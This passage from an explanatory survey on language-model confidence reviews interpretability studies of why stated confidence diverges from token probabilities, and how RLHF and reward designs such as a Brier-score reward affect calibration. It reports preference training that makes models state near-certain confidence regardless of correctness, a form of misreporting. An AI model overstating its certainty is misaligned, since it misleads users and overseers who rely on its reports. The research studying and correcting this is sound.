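The evidence for internal overconfidence is less secure. Extreme cases such as "school" would probably remain with a first-person question, but smaller negative gaps might not, and in reasoning models such gaps can come from reading only the final token. For free-text answers, the type assigned to a single answer is also sensitive to the prompt. Average internal confidence differed by 0.58 between Kim and Kang's two contexts, so even a gap of 0.5 could disappear or change sign with a different prompt.

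## What inside a model makes its stated confidence differ from its token probabilities?

How researchers measure stated and internal confidence explains only part of the gap between them. Three studies from 2026 looked for the cause inside open models, and they point to two explanations. In the separate-evaluation account, a model judges its finished answer using a different computation from the one that produced it, so stated and internal confidence measure different things. In the failed-readout account, the model's activations contain good information about whether it will be right, but its stated confidence reflects little of it.

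### How a model gets from an answer to a rating

At each token position in a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which transform the activations at a single position. After the last layer, the model converts the activations at a position into logits for the next token.

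The model computes the probability of an answer's first token at the position just before the answer. It computes its confidence rating later, at the position just before the rating, when the answer is already part of the text. Nothing in this design forces the two values to match.

Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its activations can't depend on later text. Researchers can use this to find out when a model forms its confidence.

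### A confidence signal just after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines whether Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers, computes its confidence only when asked for a rating or earlier, as it finishes the answer. The main prompt contains a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a newline, and then a request for one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ends with "Confidence:". If changing the activations at the newline changes the rating, information that affects the rating was there before the request.

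The researchers first tried steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations. They took 25 correct answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 correct answers that it had rated "No chance", and computed the difference between the two groups' average activations. Adding this difference at the newline raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering had no effect at the token right after the newline. It also worked at the final colon, but the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. This order suggests that a confidence signal forms at the newline and then moves to the colon.

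Patching tests whether a position holds enough information to restore a result. Kumaran and colleagues took answers with high confidence ratings and replaced the input for every answer token with an average from other questions. This removed the information about the answer, and Gemma's rating fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activations at one position in one layer. At the newline in layer 25, this recovered 24% of the lost confidence, compared with −1% at the next token. The newline therefore carries some of the signal. In the converse test, replacing only the newline's activations with an average disrupted some of the ratings.

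To test whether the newline stores a judgment of the answer or only the answer itself, for the model to judge later, the researchers copied the newline's activations from one question to another. When a highly rated answer received the activations of a poorly rated one, its rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had a smaller effect. The result was less clear on MMLU, where the swap worked mainly from low to high confidence and the paper describes part of the effect as a non-significant trend. The swap evidence is therefore weakest on the test closest to the multiple-choice questions on which the terms internal and external overconfidence are based.

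Finally, the researchers blocked attention between chosen positions to trace how the information travels. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, because the long prompt has more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the colon.

| Blocked link | Share of ratings that changed | Layers with the strongest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to the token after the newline (control) | About 10% | – |
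| Final colon to the question and answer | About 10% | – |
| Final colon to the newline | About 21% | 30–36 |
| Newline to the answer | About 20% | 22–28 |

Information seems to flow from the answer to the newline, and from there to the colon. The paper concludes that these tests rule out the possibility that the model evaluates its answer only when asked, which goes a little too far. The tests show that the model doesn't examine the answer at the colon, but it could do so at the tokens of the request, which also come after the answer. In the long prompt, hiding the answer from every later position changed 70% of the ratings. When only the newline could attend to the answer, 40% still changed. The newline is therefore an important route but not the only one, as Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge by calling it dominant.

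### How much token probabilities explain

The same study measured how closely Gemma's stated confidence follows its token probabilities. It used six summaries of the answer tokens' log-probabilities, including the mean, the lowest value and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, the six explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the activations at the newline explained another 38%.

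The share depends on the regression. A separate analysis with a different setting put the newline's share at about 75%, compared with about 20% for the position just before the answer. The ratings are also somewhat unstable. When Gemma was given the confidence instructions before the question in one version and after the answer in another, its ratings in one explained only 40% of the variance in the other. Even so, 10% is low for a signal meant to reflect token probabilities.

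Intervening on the activations just before the answer had no effect on stated confidence. Those activations produce the logits for the answer's first token, so a rating that simply reported those logits should have changed when the researchers steered, patched or averaged out the activations. The test is limited because the prompt supplied the answer and the interventions could not alter it. The results show that the rating does not draw directly on the activations that produce the first token's logits. The two signals could still have a common cause, since an easy question could make an answer both more probable and more convincing.

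Most of the main results also held in Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, restoring the newline's activations brought back some confidence, but averaging them out did no damage. The end of the reasoning trace carried similar information, which probably served as a backup.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) investigated whether models contain information about their accuracy that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. They tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models one prompt to solve a problem, another to state how confident they were that they could solve it, and a joint prompt to do both.

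To measure accuracy, the researchers had each model attempt every question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They then trained a linear probe to predict this accuracy from a weighted sum of the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written any of its answer. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy on new questions. A second probe explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

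The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between two directions a and b measures how closely they line up:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine between the accuracy and confidence probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer. A cosine is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Miao and Ungar conclude that poor stated confidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

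They also compared the prompts using directions found in a different way. They computed the accuracy direction by subtracting the average activations for questions the model usually got wrong from those for questions it usually got right, and the confidence direction by doing the same with low and high ratings. The cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26 in layer 21 with the prompt that asked only for a rating, but fell as low as −0.63 in layer 15 with the joint prompt. The researchers call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model treats the effort of solving a problem as confidence.

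That name may be misleading. The joint prompt asks for the rating first and the solution second, and the paper reports taking activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal must therefore come from the request to do both tasks. The cosine also depends heavily on the method. In the same model, it was below 0.04 when computed from probe weights but reached 0.26 when computed from differences between averages, even without the joint prompt.

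### What orthogonal directions prove

If two probe directions are orthogonal, moving the activations along one does not change the other probe's reading, but the two readings can still rise and fall together across questions. Suppose a model has only two activations, and the accuracy probe reads the first while the confidence probe reads the second. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the cosine between them is 0. If three questions produce the activations (0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.9), both probes give the same reading on each question. A model whose stated confidence perfectly matched its accuracy could therefore have orthogonal directions for confidence and accuracy.

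A low cosine is also expected by default. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) points out that random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Their cosine is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02, in absolute value. Trained probes often have low cosines too. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared probes for six self-monitoring traits in five models, and the average absolute cosine was below 0.06 in each model.

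A more informative measure takes into account how the activations vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis cosine, in which Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

The Mahalanobis cosine similarity of two probes is the correlation between their readings. In the example with two activations it equals 1, while the ordinary cosine is 0. For probes trained to detect true statements, it explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe worked in a new domain, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) suggests that other methods for studying models' internals may also benefit from replacing the ordinary cosine with this measure.

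A probe's direction may also differ from the one the model uses. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature can be almost orthogonal to the direction used to read it out.

An appendix by Miao and Ungar offers stronger evidence than the cosine that accuracy and confidence directions are only weakly related, as the failed-readout account requires. When they removed ten accuracy directions from the activations, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. Removing ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. The accuracy directions alone explained at most 6% of the variance in stated confidence. The strongest correlation between combinations of directions from the two sets was 0.40, so the sets are not completely unrelated.

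It is less clear that the accuracy probe measures the model's self-knowledge, because a probe applied at the end of the prompt might succeed by detecting which kinds of question are hard. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a baseline using only the prompt largely matched internal probes on factual recall. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) supports the failed-readout account. Its probes on a forecasting model recovered well-calibrated confidence that the model's stated probabilities distorted.

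The accuracy that these probes predict also differs from internal confidence. On the MATH set of mathematics problems, token probabilities had an ECE of 0.68 to 0.75 in Miao and Ungar's three models, while stated confidence had one of 0.15 to 0.36. If the activations contain good information about accuracy, these token probabilities failed to reflect it too. A failed readout can therefore explain why stated confidence differs from accuracy, but it explains why stated confidence differs from token probabilities only when those probabilities reflect the information that stated confidence lacks.

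### Components that inflate the rating

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that produce high ratings for wrong answers. They studied instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters each. Each model answered a question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99 in a separate step.

For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation in which the true answer replaced the model's own. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect", and the second version had "politician". They measured the effect by the logit gap, the average logit for six high ratings minus the average for six low ones. They kept the cases in which the true answer sharply reduced this gap, because something in the wrong answer must have pushed the rating up.

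They then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference. The estimate combines how much the swap changed the connection's signal with how sensitive the logit gap is to that signal. In Qwen, the most important components were mostly MLP blocks in the last third of its 36 layers. In Llama, they were attention heads and MLP blocks from the middle layers onwards. The 3,000 strongest connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reproduced at least 70% of the effect, and with more connections the share levelled off above 85%. Cutting them removed 74% to 79% of the logit gap on two sets of factual questions, PopQA and NQOpen.

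Zhao and colleagues also tested the components by ablation, replacing each component's output with the output it had produced after the swap. Replacing the outputs of Qwen's top ten components together reduced the logit gap on PopQA by about 8.5, from roughly 10. The reductions from replacing them one at a time add up to about 20, so the components' effects overlap. Several early MLP blocks in Llama had ranked highly but made no difference when replaced individually.

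The results of a control experiment on Qwen contradict the idea that these components react to wrong answers. The experiment used three other replacements as well as the true answer. The table shows the "architect" example beside the average change for each type of replacement.

| Replacement | Example | Average change in logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| True answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
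| Another plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase | Board game | −8.68 |

A different wrong answer reduced confidence almost as much as the correct one. The components therefore raise the rating of the answer the model originally gave, rather than detecting whether an answer is correct. This fits Kim and Kang's finding that models rate their own wrong answers slightly higher than another model's.

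The researchers kept only wrong answers whose rating fell when the true answer replaced them, so the large drop in the first row is partly a result of how they selected cases. When they ran the same search on cases where the true answer raised the rating, they found a different set of components, with none of the top ten in common. The study explains why the model rates some wrong answers highly, but not how it produces ratings in general.

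### Steering as a correction

If these components inflate the rating, weakening them should improve calibration. Zhao and colleagues averaged the change the swap caused in each of the top ten components and subtracted a multiple of it whenever the model gave a rating. They applied the same correction to every question, whether or not the model had answered it correctly. For Qwen on PopQA, subtracting half of the average change reduced the ECE from 0.492 to 0.111, but subtracting more raised it again. For Llama, the ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.020. The gain was smaller on MMLU, where Qwen's ECE fell from 0.281 to 0.188.

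Much of the improvement may come from lower ratings overall. Qwen's average stated confidence on PopQA was 66%, with an ECE of 0.492. If its ratings were too high at every level, its accuracy would be about 17%. A model that always stated 17% would then have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.14. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Steering reduced Qwen's Brier score from 0.430 to 0.130, only slightly better than the score for this constant rating.

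Platt scaling, a simpler correction, worked better than steering. It passes the ratings through an S-shaped curve fitted to answers already marked right or wrong, without changing the model. It gave a lower ECE than the best steering in all four of the paper's comparisons, including 0.008 against 0.020 for Llama on PopQA. Zhao and colleagues present the effect of steering mainly as further evidence that the components cause overconfidence, and do not claim that steering corrects it better than Platt scaling.

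For each question, Miao and Ungar use an accuracy probe to predict how likely the model is to be right, then steer the model's confidence rating towards that probability.

| Model, on MATH | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The steering direction comes from asking the same question with eleven different instructions, some of which tell the model to be very cautious, so it may capture how confident the model has been told to sound. A direction taken from the base version of Llama lowered the instruction-tuned version's average rating from 88% to 11%, or raised it to 96%. This shows that steering gives researchers almost full control over the rating. It doesn't show that the model now bases its rating on its own internal information, because the target comes from an outside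 probe trained on the model's record of right and wrong answers. Researchers could display the probe's number directly instead of steering the model.

*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective method. Models solved mathematics problems and then answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether they were confident. Qwen3-4B chose "yes" for 97.5% of its answers. The method changed the strength of certain attention heads only when a probe detected signs that a confident answer was wrong. It turned 82% of the "yes" ratings on wrong answers into "no", along with 11% of those on right answers. The AUROC rose from 0.665 to 0.903, so the method did more than lower every rating. Gemma 3 4B improved less, with changes to 53% of the ratings on wrong answers and 12% of those on right ones.

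This result supports the failed-readout account, because the activations contained information about errors that Qwen's ratings barely reflected. Like Miao and Ungar's method, though, the probe needed marked answers to learn which activations go with errors.

### Separate evaluation or failed readout?

The three main studies asked different questions of models of different sizes, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to.

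| | Kumaran and colleagues | Miao and Ungar | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Gemma 3 27B | Three families, 7–8 billion parameters | Two models, 3 billion parameters |
| What the model rates | An earlier answer, shown in the prompt | Its chance of solving the problem | The answer it has just given |
| What the researchers compare with the rating | Token log-probabilities and activations after the answer | Accuracy over repeated attempts | The effect of swapping the answer |
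| Explanation | A separate evaluation of the answer | A failed readout of accuracy | Components that inflate the rating |

In Miao and Ungar's experiment, the model gives its rating before it has an answer. The rating can't draw on a signal that forms just after the answer, so their result neither confirms nor refutes the Gemma result.

All three findings could hold in a single model, which would judge its finished answer from evidence that token probabilities miss, leave out other information about its accuracy, and then raise the rating further in its later layers. The order would fit, since in Gemma the signal from the newline reaches the final colon around the middle of the network, and most of the components that Zhao and colleagues found act at the final position in the middle and late layers. Nobody has traced all the steps in the same model, so this combination is an inference.

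There is still disagreement over what the separate evaluation measures. Kumaran and colleagues say it assesses how well the answer fits the question. Their experiments show that a signal after the answer affects the rating and that token probabilities account for little of it, but neither result shows that the signal measures quality. Probes could predict correctness from activations at the newline, but also from activations at positions where interventions had no effect. The steering direction came only from right answers, so it can't represent the difference between right and wrong ones. In a later study, Kumaran found that the state after the answer is a better predictor of whether the model will stand by the answer than of whether the answer is right.

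To test the accounts against each other, researchers could train an accuracy probe at the newline, remove the directions it uses, and ask for the rating as usual. If the ratings still separated right from wrong answers as well as before, the model would not be using the information in those directions. If they became much worse at it, the ratings would depend on that information, and the failed-readout account would be wrong for that model.

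None of the three studies sorted answers into internal and external overconfidence, so every entry in the table is an inference about how a mechanism could produce the two patterns.

| Mechanism | External overconfidence | Internal overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evaluation | Similar options share the probability, but the chosen answer fits the question well | One option is far better than the others, but it still fits the question badly |
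| Failed readout | Token probabilities reflect real doubt, but the rating stays high | Token probabilities reflect a likely right answer, but the rating stays low |
| Inflating components | Late layers raise the rating of the model's own answer | Not explained |

The separate-evaluation account fits "teeth" if a similar option took some of the probability from it, and "discreet shouting" if the other options were even worse. On this account, neither signal has to be faulty.

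The failed-readout account allows a gap in either direction, so something else has to explain which way the rating goes. A habit of giving high ratings would explain external overconfidence, while a cautious instruction or an oddly worded question might explain internal overconfidence. The inflating components only push the rating up, so a case like "school" would need a different mechanism, such as components that lower ratings.

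OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights, so outside researchers can't run these tests on the original examples, but they could look for similar cases in an open model such as Gemma. If swapping the activations at the newline closed the gap between stated confidence and token probabilities, the mismatch would come from the judgement formed after the answer. If the gap stayed the same, the cause would probably be in another route from the answer to the rating, or in the later layers.

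## How does training change the two signals, and can it bring them together?

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to produce token probabilities that match how often its answers are right. Later training on instructions and human preferences can push both internal and stated confidence too high.

### Why predicting text leads to calibrated probabilities

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose option A is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of two-option question. If the model gives A a probability of 0.70, its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.70 − 0.4 ln 0.30, or 0.696. At a probability of 0.60, the loss falls to 0.673, the lowest possible value. A lasting gap between probability and accuracy is therefore an error that training can reduce.

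The argument is simplest when one token holds the whole answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest base model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests when the prompt listed lettered options. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the model chose too rarely. The same bias would complicate checking an answer such as "discreet shouting" by adding "none of these" to the options, since the answer's probability could stay high simply because the model avoids the new option.

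In free text, where one answer can be worded many ways, it is less obvious that training would calibrate the model's confidence in an answer's meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample 50 answers to a question, group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They prove that this confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no simple rule for adjusting it, such as lowering it to 60% wherever it is 70%, would reduce the loss.

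The rest of their explanation is partly conjecture. They assume pretraining finds any such rule that is easy to learn. A rule about meanings should be easy to learn if the model can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will divide among meanings. The model can then raise or lower the probability of every version of "Paris" together, starting with the first token.

More than 650 experiments broadly fit this account. Base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters were nearly all well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. The base models were underconfident when they solved mathematics problems step by step. On school-level problems, for example, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a weak plurality of the samples. The theory doesn't predict calibration in this case, because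 a model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard problem before working through it.

### What preference training does to token probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested a model after RLHF, and its probabilities looked badly calibrated. Dividing all its logits by 2.5 (the temperature) before applying the softmax largely fixed this on three tests. In a two-option question, this lowers a probability of 0.97 to 0.80. RLHF seems to have exaggerated differences in confidence that were still informative.

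A change of scale like this can create a mismatch. If the model states a confidence of 0.75, the gap before the adjustment is −0.22, which counts as internal overconfidence with a margin of 0.2. After the adjustment, the gap is −0.05, which is within the margin.

Calibration plots in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report showed the same effect of RLHF on multiple-choice questions. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, credit that report with observing the effect first, though Kadavath and colleagues had published the same observation a year earlier.

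Later models show the pattern too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. They also ran the instruction-tuned versions without the chat format, to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the training. The table gives the average ECE.

| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
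| Token probabilities | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated on a worded scale | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The figures cover all four options for each question, not just the one the model chose. This makes comparisons between rows misleading, because a model can give all four options high ratings but not high token probabilities. Within each row, though, training caused most of the deterioration, and the chat format added a little more.

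"Instruction tuning" covers several methods, which may not harm calibration equally. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example responses with the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. This fits their theory, which predicts calibration only for models trained with a loss like cross-entropy, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

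Xiao and colleagues attribute the damage to "preference collapse". After preference training, a model favours the preferred response more strongly than people do:

P(preferred) / (P(preferred) + P(rejected)) > share of people who prefer it

A simple case shows why rewards can have this effect. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to response B, and the model earns 1 point whenever a rater prefers its response. If it gives A with probability p, its expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p. The reward is highest at p = 1, whereas cross-entropy on the raters' choices would be lowest at p = 0.6. In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which limits the shift.

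According to Xiao and colleagues, the tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right. The preference-trained models they studied had an ECE of 14% to 20%.

### Why preference training can raise stated confidence

RLHF usually relies on a reward model, which learns from people's choices between responses and then scores the chatbot's outputs during training. If the reward model scores confident responses higher, the chatbot will learn to sound confident.

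Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by adding confidence ratings to pairs of good and bad responses from a standard test of reward models. They drew high ratings at random from 7 to 10 and low ratings from 0 to 3. When two copies of the same response differed only in the rating, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even if the response was a bad one. When the good response had a low rating and the bad one a high rating, the reward models scored the bad response higher much more often than they did without ratings.

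The effect on trained chatbots is less consistent. Leng and colleagues report that ordinary RLHF makes stated confidence worse calibrated, but their results for Llama 3 8B show a lower ECE in nine of twelve comparisons. Higher accuracy may explain some of this improvement. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4% and ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173. If the ratings were too high at every level, these figures imply that the average rating rose from about 0.93 to 0.94, a smaller increase than the one in accuracy.

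The ordinary RLHF prompts did not ask for a rating, so the reward model's bias towards high ratings could have little effect. In another version, the researchers added a request for a rating to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. On a set of counting problems, Llama then had an accuracy of 50.3%, an ECE of 0.497 and an AUROC of 0.5. A model that rated every answer as 100% certain would have exactly these figures, because its ECE would equal its error rate and its ratings couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The figures for direct answers to school mathematics problems fit the same pattern, with an accuracy of 10.5% and an ECE of 0.895. This is the strongest evidence that a biased reward model can push stated confidence to the top of the scale.

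### How training moves answers between the four types

The two mechanisms act on different signals, so they change an answer's type in different ways. The table shows the effects if each mechanism is strong enough to move its signal from low to high.

| Type before training | Only internal confidence rises | Only stated confidence rises | Both rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent discordance | Internal overconfidence | External overconfidence | Consistent alignment |
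| External overconfidence | Consistent alignment | No change | Consistent alignment |
| Internal overconfidence | No change | Consistent alignment | Consistent alignment |

If both mechanisms are strong, most answers, including wrong ones, count as consistent alignment. The mismatch then shrinks because both signals are too high. Zhang and colleagues found higher averages on both signals in instruction-tuned models than in base models, which is what this combination would produce.

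Training that rewards caution would lower stated confidence instead. If internal confidence stayed high, answers would move from consistent alignment to internal overconfidence.

### What stated confidence should match

Developers can train stated confidence to match internal confidence or to match correctness. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with an internal confidence of 0.70 and a stated confidence of 0.95, and gets 40 right.

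| Training | Internal | Stated | Stated − internal | Stated − accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.95 | +0.25 | +0.55 |
| Match stated to internal confidence | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | +0.30 |
| Match stated confidence to correctness | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Match both signals to correctness | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Training a model's stated confidence to match its internal confidence closes the mismatch but copies the error in the token probabilities. Training it to match correctness instead gives the user an accurate figure but turns external overconfidence into internal overconfidence. The two targets would be nearly the same for a well-calibrated base model, but they can be far apart for a chatbot whose probabilities have collapsed onto one option.

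Token probabilities can serve as a target without an answer key. But the developer would have to choose a context in which to score them, and the model would learn to state whatever figure that context produced.

Correcting both signals also requires fixing the token probabilities. Xiao and colleagues fine-tune a preference-trained model on questions with known answers. One version also groups the questions by the model's confidence and pulls the confidence in each group towards the group's accuracy. Their methods reduced the ECE of token probabilities from 14–20% to 2–7%. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base version of a model to recalibrate the post-trained version.

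Leng and colleagues take the quality of the response as the target for stated confidence. One of their methods retrains the reward model to prefer high ratings on good responses and low ratings on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the response without its rating, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A high rating adds reward when the response scores above average and subtracts it when the response scores below. On CommonsenseQA, this cut Llama's ECE from 0.173 to 0.046, so the ratings became more realistic on average. The AUROC hardly changed, at 0.58, which means the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

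The formula also has a weakness as an incentive, because it favors extreme ratings. The adjustment is proportional to s − 0.5, so the best rating is always 1 if the response is likely to score above average and 0 if it isn't, never a value in between such as 0.6.

### The Brier score as a reward

The Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome, does reward intermediate ratings. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract it from the usual reward for a correct answer:

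reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the best policy is to state the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. If p is 0.6, stating a confidence of 0.6 gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating a confidence of 1 gives 0.20.

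Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The choice of score matters too. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with p at 0.6 would have an expected reward of about −0.07, which is lower than the reward of 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

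Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that some answers would be uncertain. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty and a numerical confidence score. For comparison, they trained the same base model by rewarding only correctness.

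| | Correctness reward | Correctness and Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| ECE on six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The first model's figures again match those of a model that is always certain, since its accuracy of 63% means an error rate of 0.37. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a related problem. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

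The Brier reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward, not the written analysis. Asking the first model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only to 0.34, while the second model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09. However, an ECE of 0.21 on other datasets is still high. A separate classifier trained to judge the first model's answers also did nearly as well on the original task, with an ECE of 0.07. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model states about its reasoning.

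This training may produce internal overconfidence. In the model trained with the correctness reward, the average token probability of the answer had an ECE of 0.36. The model's accuracy was 63%, so its internal confidence averaged about 0.99 if the probabilities were too high throughout. The Brier-trained model's average stated confidence must lie within 0.03 of its accuracy of 62%. If its token probabilities were as high as the first model's, its stated confidence would average about 0.37 below its internal confidence.

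That is an inference, because the researchers report token probabilities only for the first model. It also depends on how internal confidence is measured, since reasoning tends to inflate the probability of the final tokens. Agreement among repeated samples might show a much smaller mismatch, or none.

### Teaching Gemma to state its consistency

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state in one reply the confidence that ten sampled answers would reveal. Before training, Gemma gave a top rating to 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.554. A linear probe on its activations reached an AUROC of up to 0.837, so the activations contained far more information about the model's errors than its ratings did.

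Cacioli preregistered the design and the rules for judging the outcome. Gemma answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and was to learn a rating for each question based on how many of its answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Each training example paired Gemma's most common answer to a question with the rating for that question. To avoid teaching Gemma false answers, Cacioli planned to keep only questions on which the most common answer was right. A control model was trained on the same answers with the ratings shuffled.

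The registered experiment failed. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter probably caused this. It had removed 893 questions, most of which had a target of 5%. Nearly all of the 1,107 that remained had a target of 95%, so Gemma could fit them by always giving a high rating.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while the shuffled control stayed at 0.501. But the new ratings were almost all either 5% or 95%:

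| Stated confidence | Answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |

The ratings separated good answers from bad ones fairly well but were too extreme as probabilities. Accuracy was again lower than before training, at 49.7%. Since it fell just as far when the training examples contained only right answers, the false answers probably didn't cause the drop.

The paper presents the ratings as a measure of Gemma's own consistency that needs no outside judge of correctness, but counting how many of the ten answers are right requires an answer key. If Gemma gave the same wrong answer ten times, it would be perfectly consistent, yet its target would be 5%. The study therefore trained stated confidence towards correctness, and its success is weak evidence about whether a model can learn to report an internal signal. Testing that would require setting the target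 to the share of answers that match the most common one, right or wrong.

The low ratings may also have created new mismatches with internal confidence. With a margin of 0.2, an answer rated 5% would count as internal overconfidence if its internal confidence was above 0.25. The study does not report that comparison.

Another result, on MMLU, needs replication before anyone relies on it. After the second round of training, Gemma's accuracy appeared to rise from 54.2% to 77.4%, and the AUROC of its ratings from 0.535 to 0.616. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured 58.1% for the same model on MMLU and 74.5% for Gemma 3 27B, which is nearly seven times larger. The studies used different selections of questions, but training on 2,000 trivia examples is unlikely to close the gap between the two models. Training also changed the format of Gemma's answers, so Cacioli had to score them with a different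 program, which may account for some of the apparent gain.

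## When the two signals disagree, which better predicts a correct answer?

Internal confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, but stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated. Some studies that seem to contradict each other measured different things.

### Evidence for stated confidence

The best-known result in favour of stated confidence comes from Tian and colleagues (2023), who tested chatbots trained with RLHF, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, on trivia, science questions and questions about common misconceptions. The models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their "conditional probabilities", often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE). The results were mixed for Claude 1 and Llama 2.

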